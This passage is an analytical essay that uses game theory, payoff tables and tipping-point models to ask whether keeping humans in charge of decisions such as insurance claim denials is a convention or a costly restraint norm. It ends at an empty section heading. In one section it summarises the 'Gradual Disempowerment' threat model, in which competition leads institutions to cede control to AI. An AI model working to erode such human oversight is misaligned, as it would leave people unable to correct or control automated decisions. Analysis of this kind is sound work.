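# Human Authority over AI: Coordination Convention or Costly Restraint Norm?

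## What are the two games, and why does it matter which one describes human authority over AI?

Many institutions, including courts, hospitals, banks and armies, expect a person rather than an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make or approve their important decisions. Some of these expectations are set in law, and others are only habit. The expectation may be a convention, which each institution follows because the others do, as drivers keep to one side of the road. Or it may be a norm of costly restraint, which each institution would gain by breaking, as a fishing boat gains by exceeding its quota. The two explanations lead to different forecasts of what will happen as AI systems improve. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the difference precise.

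Health insurance in the United States is a case small enough to work through. Before paying for an operation or a drug, an insurer often decides whether the treatment is medically necessary, and insurers now use software to help. The national association of insurance commissioners surveyed 93 companies, and 84% of those that responded used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health business, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health information nonprofit KFF. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) argues that the software has made these decisions less accurate and more opaque in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of a large public insurance programme.

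State legislators have responded mainly by letting only people deny coverage. Illinois law lets only a "clinical peer" deny a treatment as unnecessary. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), four more states passed laws against AI denials in 2025. One of these, Arizona's, requires a health care provider to review each case independently before the insurer denies it. Many insurers also pledged that year that medical professionals would review denials made on clinical grounds.

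Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers, and each must choose whether a doctor or an AI system settles its disputed claims. Choosing a doctor is *keep*, and choosing an AI system is *delegate*. The human-authority norm is the shared expectation that a person makes, or can effectively overrule, a given class of decisions. An insurer can respect the norm for refusals while its software approves thousands of routine claims, because few people object to automated approval.

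### Real authority and nominal sign-off

Much depends on what "effectively" means. Doctors have real authority if they read the file, have time to think about it and can reverse the software's recommendation, but only nominal authority if they click through a long queue and accept every recommendation. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz points out that most of the state legislation he has seen would require a human sign-off without specifying what that means, and that people tend over time to approve whatever a computer suggests.

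*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) adapts its title from "greenwashing" and uses the term for companies and commentators who advertise a "human in the loop" with no evident effect on the outcome. It proposes asking who the person is, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention changes anything. It also identifies a legal temptation for companies. Some rights under the European Union's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may put a decision outside those rights by adding a person to the process, even one who does nothing. Washington State's law, in force since June 2026, goes further than most towards real authority. It bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a refusal and requires the human reviewer to evaluate the patient's own clinical history, as PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails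 on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports.

In both games, nominal sign-off counts as delegating, because the insurer gets the savings from automation and the software decides who gets treated. The norm could therefore be largely gone even if every refusal letter still carried a doctor's name.

### Three payoff tables

A payoff table lists what each actor gets from each combination of choices. The numbers here are illustrative. They represent profit and other advantages to the insurer, not counting any punishment or guilt for breaking the norm. In each cell, the left number is insurer A's payoff and the right number is insurer B's.

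Suppose both insurers deal with the same hospitals, and each hospital can manage only one procedure for disputed claims. If both insurers use doctors, the hospital's physicians argue their cases by telephone. If both use AI, the hospital's software exchanges files with the insurers' software. If one uses doctors and the other uses AI, claims pile up and both insurers lose business. This is a coordination game, in which each actor does best by matching what the others do.

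| Coordination game | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **A delegates** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps, A gets 4 by keeping and 0 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and 0 by keeping. B faces the same payoffs. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no actor would gain by changing course alone, and this table has one where both keep and another where both delegate. The insurers would rather both keep their doctors, but if both were delegating, either one would lose by switching back alone.

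If hospitals can instead cope with any mixture of human and AI review, and AI review simply costs less, the insurers face a prisoner's dilemma. An insurer that delegates alone can cut its premiums and take its rival's customers. If both delegate, both cut premiums, so neither gains customers, and both face angry patients and lawsuits.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
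| **A delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping. If B delegates, A gets 1 by delegating and 0 by keeping. A gets one point more by delegating whatever B does, so delegating is what game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to delegate and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept.

The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all hold their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. For the insurers, the stag might be public trust. Employers and patients trust health plans and pay for good ones if both insurers use doctors. If only one insurer delegates, it saves on salaries but damages the trust both depend on, and ends up slightly worse off than if it had kept its doctors. The other insurer still pays its doctors and also suffers from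 the loss of trust.

| Stag hunt | B keeps | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps, A gets 4 by keeping and 3 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by keeping. There are again two equilibria, so the stag hunt is a coordination game in the broad sense. But keeping is now risky, because it can bring A 0, while delegating always brings at least 2. If A puts the chance that B keeps at *q*, keeping is worth 4*q* on average and delegating is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should keep only when *q* is above two thirds.

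Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, writes that people in a prisoner's dilemma have to overcome a temptation to defect, while people in a stag hunt have to be sure the others will cooperate. He also notes that swapping the two highest payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, which enforceable sanctions can do, turns it into a stag hunt.

The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, and KFF warns that this could nullify state protections in claims review. If both insurers use doctors and the legal duty to do so disappears overnight, what happens next depends on the game. In the coordination game, both keep using doctors because neither wants to differ from the other. In the stag hunt, they keep using doctors as long as each trusts the other to do the same, though a rumour might be enough to break that trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, both delegate to AI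 as soon as they can, unless something other than the law restrains them.

### Conventions and social norms

Philosophers and social scientists worked on this distinction long before AI gave it a new use. The starting point is David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), whose account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). Lewis treated a convention as a solution to a recurring coordination problem. His definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, has five conditions. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if, in every instance of the situation:

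1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do;
5. there is some incompatible regularity which everyone would likewise prefer all to follow, provided that at least all but one followed it.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow for exceptions.

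The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary, meaning that the group could have settled on something else, but people can still prefer one option. In the coordination table above, both insurers prefer doctors to AI review, 4 to 3, and using doctors is still a convention because each would want to use AI review if the other did. Someone who believes that human judgement is better can therefore consistently regard human authority as a convention.

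Keeping in the prisoner's dilemma fails the fourth condition, since an insurer whose rival keeps would rather delegate. In the stag hunt, keeping passes the fourth condition, but delegating cannot serve as the alternative that the fifth requires, because an insurer that delegates gets 3 if its rival keeps and only 2 if its rival also delegates, so it prefers that its rival keep. The philosopher Seumas Miller used the stag hunt to argue that Lewis's definition is too narrow, because hunting stag seems to be a convention. A looser definition avoids this problem by treating a convention as a regularity that people follow because others follow it, and that no one gains by departing from alone. This definition covers keeping in both the coordination game and the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

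Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the prisoner's dilemma a theory of its own in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977). She held that certain familiar norms are solutions to problems that game theory can describe. In the summary of Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, norms of honour answer prisoner's dilemmas, norms of driving answer coordination problems, and norms of private property answer situations of inequality, where they protect the better placed. (A rule that reserves decisions for licensed professionals presumably protects the professionals as well, whatever else it does.)

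Ullmann-Margalit thought that people in a prisoner's dilemma could not easily reach the better outcome without "a norm, backed by appropriate sanctions". *Where Do Norms Come From?*, Sunstein's (2016) review of her book, discusses examples such as paying income tax and keeping promises. The need for a norm grows with the number of people involved and with how often the dilemma recurs. Coordination norms are simpler because the parties' interests largely coincide, and they mostly need to know which choice to settle on, such as where to meet.

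Sunstein questions her account of what keeps a norm in place. She writes a good deal about social pressure, but he thinks most people would pay their taxes even if nobody were watching, because they believe it is right. He also notes her remark that every decision is a coordination problem for a thorough conformist, who aims to do what others do. So an insurer's board that keeps doctors on its claims desk only because respectable insurers do so is playing a coordination game, even if its accountants could show that AI review would save money.

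Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), distinguishes conventions from social norms by people's preferences and expectations. Following a convention does not conflict with self-interest: once I expect others to use a sign language, I want to use it too. Social norms often require people to act against their self-interest, and people follow them because they prefer to conform provided they hold two expectations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains, the empirical expectation is that enough others conform, and the normative expectation is that enough others think one ought to conform, and may punish those who do not. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, contrasts this conditional preference with moral norms, which people follow unconditionally. People may tolerate someone not paying dues because nobody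 else pays, but they don't accept the same excuse for murder.

A thought experiment about an insurer's claims director illustrates these definitions. First, she learns that every rival still uses doctors rather than AI, but that nobody would mind if she switched. If she keeps her doctors because differing from her rivals would lose the company business, she is following a convention. If she switches, she was following a social norm before. Then she learns that every rival has already switched. If she still keeps her doctors, she has a moral commitment.

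In Bicchieri's account, a social norm changes the game once it exists. People who hold the right expectations no longer rank exploiting a cooperative partner above cooperating with one, so the original prisoner's dilemma acquires a second equilibrium in which both cooperate. If their expectations fail, they return to the original game. So the question of which game they are playing can have two correct answers, one for the payoffs without the norm and one for the payoffs with it. Under a costly restraint norm, each actor forgoes a private gain for a shared benefit, and that gain is what delegation would bring if nobody punished it or felt guilty about it.

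In *Social Norms of Coordination and Cooperation* (2018), Gerry Mackie concludes that so sharp a split between conventions and social norms is untenable, after running into repeated confusion when he applied it to real practices and taught it to students and practitioners. He holds that a social norm exists wherever members of a group believe that a rule is both typical and approved among them. Like Ullmann-Margalit's original scheme, his account includes norms that solve coordination problems and norms that solve cooperation problems, and he argues that approval and disapproval influence both. Lewis had conceded part of this in 1969, when he argued that people will tend to reproach anyone who breaks a convention.

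Mackie's objection is a good one, but it doesn't change the payoff tables. If people are also indignant when someone breaks a convention, their indignation is not enough to identify a costly restraint norm, and public anger at an insurer that automates its refusals is compatible with either game. Insurers' own declarations don't settle the question either. When the chief executive of Cigna told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", he showed that he knew what his audience expected, but not whether his company would gain by violating that expectation.

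### Why the question arises for AI

The best-known statement of the claim that human authority is costly is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well, and the paper attributes this partly to their need for human labour and cooperation. AI may end that dependence by offering a more competitive substitute for people in almost every role, including decision-making. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would then probably suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage" against firms that cede control to AI, and over time those who give in to this pressure would displace those who resist it. People couldn't simply rely on law or custom to stop the process, because the companies that profit from automation would use their growing wealth to influence both. The paper argues that this could end in a permanent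 loss of human influence, even if no one plans it and no AI system seizes power.

This is an argument from incentives, with no measurement of how much any firm gains by delegating. Its central claim, that companies with human reviewers lose ground to automated rivals, would fit any of the three games, because a lone keeper gets 0 in all three payoff tables. The games differ in the payoff to the actor who delegates first, while everyone else still keeps. That actor drops from 4 to 0 in the coordination game and from 4 to 3 in the stag hunt, but rises from 3 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that competition will push institutions out of human control from a starting point where nearly everyone keeps, then either delegating first must raise an actor's payoff or something else must start the process.

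Competition itself might be that something. The lone delegator in the stag hunt earns less than before, but it earns 3 while its rival earns 0. Where firms survive by outdoing each other, and investors move their money to whoever is ahead, an insurer might accept a smaller profit to ruin a competitor. If insurers cared only about their lead over each other, delegating would be a dominant strategy even with the stag hunt's payoffs, because it turns a tie into a lead of 3 when the rival keeps, and a deficit of 3 into a tie when the rival delegates. Whether real firms face that kind of pressure over the decisions they now leave to people is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between an insurer, a hospital patient and an army.

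The first question is which game people, firms and states play when they leave a decision with a person. The second is whether the standard tipping models' predictions of an abrupt flip still hold if human authority is a costly restraint. Those models explain how a convention can give way suddenly once enough people abandon it, but they assume a coordination game.

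## How do tipping models make a convention flip abruptly?

Most insurers have many rivals, so we need to extend the two-player tables. Suppose a share *x* of an insurer's rivals keep, and the insurer's payoff is the average of its payoffs against each rival in the table. In the coordination game, keeping earns 4 against each keeper and nothing against each delegator, for an average of 4*x*. Delegating earns an average of 3(1 − *x*). The insurer therefore prefers to keep if 4*x* ≥ 3(1 − *x*), or *x* ≥ 3/7, about 43%. This minimum share is the insurer's threshold.

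In the stag hunt, the threshold is two thirds, as it was for a single rival, with the share *x* replacing the probability *q*. So if everyone starts by keeping, delegators must exceed 57% of the group in the coordination game before the rest want to join them, but only a third in the stag hunt.

At the threshold, where three sevenths of insurers keep in the coordination game, keeping and delegating have equal payoffs, so no insurer has a reason to switch. The balance is unstable, though, and this produces the simplest form of abrupt flip, in which a small change in the number of dissenters sets off a much larger one. If one keeper switches, delegating becomes slightly more profitable than keeping, so a second switches, and the advantage grows with each departure until no keepers remain. One extra keeper would set off the same process in the other direction. A large group that starts with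 42% keepers therefore ends with none, while one that starts with 44% ends with only keepers.

If everyone in a group keeps human authority, ordinary self-interest won't bring the group to the tipping point, because whoever delegates first loses by it. A committed minority, people or firms who stick to one behaviour whatever others do, can bring it there. Start-ups that never hired doctors to review claims might be an example. Once they make up more than a third of the market in the stag hunt, the other insurers do better by delegating too. Commitment can also protect the norm. If the law required three sevenths of insurers to use doctors in the coordination game, or two thirds in the stag hunt, the rest would use them voluntarily.

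Better AI can move these thresholds long before it changes anyone's behaviour. Suppose two insurers that both delegate came to earn 36 each in the coordination game instead of 3. Keeping would then be worthwhile only if at least 90% of the group kept, yet a group in which everyone kept would go on keeping, because a lone delegator would still get 0. An observer might see no change for years, until a little over a tenth of insurers switched to delegating and the rest followed. In the stag hunt, the payoff to a lone delegator matters most. If it rises from 3 to 3.5, four fifths of the group must keep for keeping to be worthwhile. Above 4, delegating earns more whatever the others do, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

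### When people have different thresholds

So far the insurers have been identical. In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what happens when people differ. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig et al., 2025) traces the phrase "tipping point" to 1950s research on American neighbourhoods, where residents began to leave once the racial mix passed a certain level. In Schelling's model of this process, each household that left gave the next one more reason to go. He saw the same pattern in jaywalking, applause, bank runs and attendance at faculty seminars. His main finding, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, was that one group may have several equilibria.

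Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, took the idea of a threshold from Schelling and applied it to riots. He counted the people who had joined rather than those who had not, so a person's threshold is the proportion of the group who must already have joined before that person does. By this count, an insurer that keeps human authority only while two thirds of its rivals keep it has a delegation threshold of one third. Thresholds differ because people gain and risk different amounts by joining.

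Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each with a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

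Let *r*(*t*) be the proportion who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*r*) the proportion whose thresholds are no higher than *r*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)], and the process stops where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread, is below about 12.2, the riot stops at around six people or fewer, but just above 12.2 nearly everyone joins. The average threshold hasn't changed, but the wider spread supplies enough early joiners to keep the riot growing.

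Two places with the same attitudes can therefore behave quite differently. Granovetter considered a city whose population has evenly spread thresholds, and where crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of these crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. More than half of the crowds will therefore produce one rioter or none, even though everyone in a perfectly representative crowd would riot.

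This fragility may come partly from the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people occasionally join too early or hold back too long. Most of the unpredictability disappeared, because when nobody had the threshold needed to continue a cascade, someone usually joined by mistake and kept it going. Such mistakes could also start a cascade in a group that had no instigator, especially a large group. A single stubborn firm is therefore a weaker safeguard for human authority than Granovetter's square suggests.

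Thresholds can come from payoffs rather than temperament, as Heal and Kunreuther (2007) show in *Social Reinforcement*. One of their examples can be adapted to claims review. Suppose ten insurers are numbered 1 to 10. An insurer that keeps human authority earns one point for each other insurer that keeps it, and an insurer that delegates to AI earns 0.91 times its own number. If all ten keep human authority, each earns 9. Insurer 10 can earn 9.1 by delegating, so it does. Insurer 9 would now earn 8 by keeping human authority and 8.19 by delegating, so it delegates too. Insurer 8 then faces a choice between 7 and 7.28 and also delegates, and so on down to insurer 1, which ends up with 0.91. Insurer 10 gains 0.1 points overall, while the other nine all end up with less than the 9 they started with, even though each chose to delegate.

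### An experiment with names

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) varied the size of a dissenting minority and observed what happened. Historians and sociologists had described many sudden changes of custom but couldn't run that test. The experiment divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw the same photograph of a face. In each round, the software paired the members at random, and both typed a name for the face. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though winnings couldn't fall below zero. Players saw only what they and their partner had typed and didn't know how many others were playing.

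Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates then began typing another, such as "Mary", and stuck to it until the game ended. Confederates made up less than 25% of the players in five groups and between 25% and 31% in the other five.

Every minority that made up 21% of its group or less failed, while every minority of 25% or more won over a majority. Centola and colleagues report that in the groups where the minority failed, on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name by the last round. With minorities of 25% to 27%, uptake reached between 72% and 100%, and the minority of 31% achieved complete consensus. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success. There were only ten groups, but the difference in outcomes was large.

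Calling the face Mary paid players the same as calling it anything else, as long as their partner chose the same name. The two matching cells in a payoff table would therefore be equal, and the threshold derived at the start of this section would be one half. On that reasoning, a quarter of the group should not have been enough to flip the convention.

### Why a quarter was enough

The players didn't know what share of the group used each name and could judge only from their recent partners. A player who met several confederates in a row could be misled into typing the new name, which then misled others. Centola and colleagues modeled people as using whichever name they had heard most often in their last *M* encounters. With *M* between 9 and 13, the model correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices. With *M* set at 12 and a large population, the convention in the model flips when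 the committed minority reaches about 24%.

Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, solved this model exactly. Their method is easiest to follow with a memory of three. Let *r* be the proportion of all the names spoken that are the new one. The chance that at least two of the last three names a person heard were new is 3*r*² − 2*r*³, and that person will then use the new name too. If a committed share *c* always uses it, the group comes to rest only where

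*r* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³).

Complete conversion, *r* = 1, always satisfies this equation. Any other resting point must satisfy (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)(1 + 2*r*) = 1. The product (1 − *r*)(1 + 2*r*) has a maximum of 9/8, at *r* = 1/4, so no other resting point exists once *c* exceeds 1/9, or about 11.1%. The old name survives a committed minority of 11%, although people use the new one almost a quarter of the time, but it disappears completely when the minority is 12%.

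The flip is abrupt because the stable state that preserves the old convention disappears when the minority reaches a critical size. Below that size, there are two mixed states, one stable and one unstable. As the minority grows, the two states move closer together until they merge and disappear, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation. With no stable mixed state left, the whole group converts.

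| Encounters remembered | Committed minority needed to flip the group |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | any at all |
| 3 or 4 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 40% |
| no limit | 50% |

The figure of about 25% therefore depends on how many encounters people take into account. An insurer's board that looks at what competitors did last quarter is easier to tip than one that remembers twenty years of industry practice. The 50% ceiling applies only when both options have equal payoffs. With the coordination table's payoffs of 4 and 3, and boards that can see the whole market, dissenters would need to reach 57%.

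### An experiment with changing preferences

Insurers, unlike the players in the naming game, may come to prefer one option. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) tested what happens when people gradually come to want a change but would still lose by making it alone. They put 1,020 students into 54 experimental societies of 20 people each, with smaller groups in one condition. In every round, each player met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but in each round every player had some chance of coming to prefer green, and after enough rounds they all did. The players knew this would happen.

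What held them back was a penalty for failing to match. It grew with the number of people in the society who chose the other colour, so it fell hardest on those who moved first. Write *g* for the private gain from choosing the colour one prefers, and *p* for the penalty when everyone else chooses the other. Green becomes worth choosing, for a player who doesn't expect to influence anybody, once the share of others choosing it reaches

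½ − *g*/(2*p*).

If the gain is tiny, a player will switch to green only after nearly half the others have. As the gain approaches the penalty, the required share falls towards zero. If the gain exceeded the penalty, players would choose green even if no one else did.

The researchers set this tipping threshold at different levels by changing *g* and *p*. None of six societies switched to green when the threshold was 43%, while all six did at 30% and five of six did at 23%. Their model had predicted that switching would become much less likely once the threshold rose above about 35%. That figure refers to the threshold, not to the size of a successful minority. The researchers planted no confederates, so each society had to produce its own first movers. When the threshold was below about 35%, enough people were willing to bear the early losses. When it was higher, the first movers gave up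 before the others found it worthwhile to follow.

In six more societies, the players chose the penalty themselves. They could have set low penalties for dissent, but their choices put the average threshold at 40%, and only one society changed. Including these six, the model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 societies. Players tended to raise the penalty after a mismatch reduced their payoff, so people who would have gained from the change helped to block it.

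In their summary for VoxEU, a website for economic research, the three economists call this a conformity trap. In the societies with a threshold of 43%, the share choosing green never rose above 20%, even when nearly everyone would have preferred it. Information could break the trap without any change in the payoffs. Andreoni and colleagues report that a poll of the players' preferences led to a switch in five of six societies, and publicity about what most people preferred led to a switch in four of six.

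If a similar trap sustains human authority, we can't infer much about its support from its stability. Every board in an industry might privately come to prefer AI review but keep employing doctors for fear of being the only one to switch. A published survey of the boards' preferences could then do more to change the practice than years of improvement in the software. In the experiment, most of those who led the change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout, which suggests another reason why nobody might go first.

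### What has to be true for a flip

In all these models, dissent spreads only if there are gains from matching, meaning that each person who switches makes switching more attractive to the rest. Heal and Kunreuther's formal condition is that the advantage of one action over the other must rise by at least some fixed amount whenever another player adopts that action. A hospital whose software exchanges files only with other software creates gains of this kind for insurers. A fall in the price of AI review doesn't, because it benefits each insurer whatever the others do.

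People must also be able to see what others are doing. Insurers' claims desks are hard to observe from outside, and a doctor's nominal sign-off can make a company that has delegated decisions to AI look like one that has kept them with humans. This concealment could delay a flip by hiding how many companies have already moved, and a leak or a court case could then trigger it suddenly. More visibility doesn't always help dissenters. When Andreoni and colleagues gave players instant information about everyone's choices, only one of six societies changed. Players, who could see at once that most others were still choosing blue, made fewer attempts to start a change than in the ordinary version.

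Finally, thresholds must be similar enough, at least over part of the range, for one departure to trigger more than one other. Suppose that 10% of insurers delegate regardless of what others do, 40% never will, and the thresholds of the remaining half are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Granovetter's rule gives *r* = 0.1 + 0.5*r*, so delegation settles at 20%. If the share that always delegates rises to 15% and the share that never will falls to 35%, delegation settles at 30%. Each new unconditional delegator eventually brings in one follower, so delegation rises steadily rather than flipping. But in Granovetter's bell-curve crowd, many people have thresholds close to 25, so they join almost together when a riot nears that size.

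People's thresholds for change aren't always low enough for a minority to trigger a flip. Everall and colleagues suggest that for a personally costly change, such as giving up all animal products, most people might wait until about 70% of others had changed. They also describe a survey of 4,086 Americans about affirmative action, in which many people's support or opposition didn't depend on what others thought. A profession divided in this way over AI might shift a little and then stop, with some members still convinced that they should delegate authority to AI and others that humans should keep it.

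### The dispute over 25%

Activists and journalists took the famous naming experiment to mean that a committed quarter of the population can change society. In a 2023 essay, the writer James Özden called this a wild extrapolation. Pollock's commentary *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, which shares the experiment's title, reports his three objections. Naming a stranger's face is trivial compared with giving up meat or a car. The researchers paid people to agree, whereas electric cars and meat substitutes often cost buyers extra. And people form real habits among families, friends and crowds, not in a series of anonymous pairs. Özden also cited research on reusable cups that put the tipping point at 50% to 65%.

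Much of this criticism applies to the experiment's admirers. Centola and colleagues wrote that they did not expect 25% to be "a universal value for changing social conventions", and that other settings could produce other figures. The critical share also varies in their own simulations. It falls slightly when people interact with only a few neighbours instead of the whole group, and it depends heavily on how much people like the alternative.

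In the most thorough attempt to pool the evidence, Everall and colleagues reviewed modelling and empirical studies and found average tipping points of 24% and 27% respectively, with a range from 10% to 43%. But they counted a case as tipping only if a behaviour grew from a minority to a majority, so the averages describe groups that did tip and leave out those that needed more than half. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how likely a given group is to tip, and the review itself stresses that tipping is possible rather than inevitable.

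The size of the committed minority needed to flip a convention can vary widely within a single game. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes a naming game among large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The models too settled on shared names, and a committed minority could overturn those names. But the models had a built-in bias towards certain names, and it took a larger minority to overturn a favoured name than an unfavoured one. In groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agents, the bias was so strong that they abandoned the unfavoured name without any committed minority.

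How long one is prepared to wait also matters. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed dissenters who moved around a network by swapping places with their neighbours, while everyone else stayed put and followed the local majority. In many versions the dissenters always won eventually, and their numbers, their mobility and other people's memories affected only how long it took. Because the simulations include no punishment for dissent and no authority to enforce the old rule, Shymanski and colleagues apply them mainly to conventions.

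A historical flip that looks sudden can still take a generation. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) describes how footbinding ended in rural China. The Manchu government began trying to abolish the practice in 1665, but most women in the northern countryside still underwent it at the start of the twentieth century. It then disappeared from northern and central China in about 30 years. That is abrupt compared with the several centuries the practice had lasted, but it would have given a government time to notice and respond.

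Özden's point about money works in the opposite direction for human authority. In his examples the new behaviour costs more than the old, which makes change harder than the naming game suggests, but in claims review the old behaviour costs more. When Centola and colleagues simulated people who valued the alternative twice as highly as the established convention, a committed minority of less than 10% could overturn the convention. Those simulated people still earned nothing unless their partner made the same choice. An insurer that saves money by automating its claims desk, even while every rival keeps its doctors, can switch without a committed minority to follow.

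## What follows if each actor gains by delegating whatever the others do?

An insurer that saves money by delegating, whatever its rivals do, is in a many-player prisoner's dilemma with them. Schelling (1973) worked out this version of the game in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, beginning with ice hockey. After a stick injured the brain of Boston's Teddy Green, *Newsweek* looked into why professionals still skated without helmets. Bobby Hull of Chicago blamed vanity. Other players feared ridicule or thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One called it foolish not to wear a helmet, but went without "because the other guys don't", and thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. In secret ballots, players almost always favour such a rule, according to the Taipei Times (2005).

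These reasons belong to different games. A player who fears ridicule has a threshold and will wear a helmet once enough others do. A player who thinks a bare head gives him an edge will go without a helmet whatever his opponents wear, unless a rule requires one. Both might vote for the rule, and both might tell a reporter that they go without because everyone else does. When an insurance executive explains a claims policy by pointing to competitors, it is just as hard to tell which kind of reason the executive has.

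### Two payoff lines that never cross

Schelling's many-person dilemma has four conditions. Everyone faces the same choice between two actions, with the same payoffs. Each person does better by choosing the first action, whatever the others do. Each person also does better when more of the others choose the second action. Finally, a large enough group would gain by choosing the second action together, even if nobody else did.

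The two insurers' prisoner's dilemma extends to many rivals in the same way as the coordination game. If a share *x* of an insurer's rivals keep, the insurer earns 3*x* on average by keeping and 4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 3*x*, by delegating. Delegating therefore always earns one point more. Both payoffs rise with *x* because every insurer benefits from its rivals' restraint. Plotted against *x*, they are parallel lines, so there is no threshold like the one in the coordination game and the stag hunt, which is the point where the two lines cross.

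An insurer's beliefs about its rivals therefore don't affect its choice. It gains one point by delegating whether it expects them all to keep human authority or all to delegate. A rumour about their plans wouldn't make it switch, and neither would a poll of the industry's boards, because it isn't delegating to conform.

A committed minority can't tip the others either. If 40% of insurers swore never to delegate, the rest would earn 2.2 each instead of 1 and would keep delegating. Start-ups that always delegate would have no influence, because the other insurers would delegate anyway. In Granovetter's riot model, this would be a crowd in which everyone has a threshold of zero. Heal and Kunreuther's condition for tipping fails here because one insurer's choice does not change the next insurer's gain from delegating.

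The advantage of delegating can depend on how many others delegate. Schelling's whalers catch more by ignoring a quota when more of the others respect it. If delegating works the same way, because it lets an insurer take customers from slower rivals, the first insurer to delegate gains the most. Each later one gains less, but the incentive never disappears as long as the payoff lines for delegating and not delegating don't cross. In a tipping model, by contrast, the incentive grows as delegation spreads.

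The dilemma does have a smallest group that can profit from restraint on its own. In a market of eleven insurers, each has ten rivals. If four of them keep and seven delegate, each keeper faces three other keepers and earns 0.9, less than the 1 it would get if everybody delegated. If five keep, each earns 1.2, so five is the smallest coalition worth forming. But the six outsiders earn 2.5 each and still have no reason to join, and any member that leaves raises its own payoff from 1.2 to 2.2. The coalition will last only if something binds its members, such as an enforceable contract.

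Binding actors into groups that decide for their members can change the incentives. Suppose a large industry divides into two equal associations, each able to decide for all its members. If the other association keeps human authority, each member earns 3 if its own association does the same and 2.5 if it delegates. If the other association delegates, each member earns 1.5 if its own association keeps authority and 1 if it delegates. Both associations therefore keep authority, although every firm inside them would rather delegate. Schelling found that with other payoffs, two such blocs may each want to match the other, each want to do the opposite, or remain in a prisoner's dilemma.

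He also denied that the many-person dilemma is a distinct kind of problem. Where payoffs depend on the number of people who cooperate rather than the proportion, the payoff lines for cooperating and defecting may cross in a large group even if they never cross in a small one. For example, insurers that keep human authority might share the fixed cost of a panel of independent doctors. With 50 insurers in the market, the panel might cost each member more than AI review even if all of them joined. With 200, it might cost less once most had joined, and the market would then have two equilibria. Evidence of a dilemma in one market is therefore weak evidence of one in a market four times the size.

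### Change that follows costs

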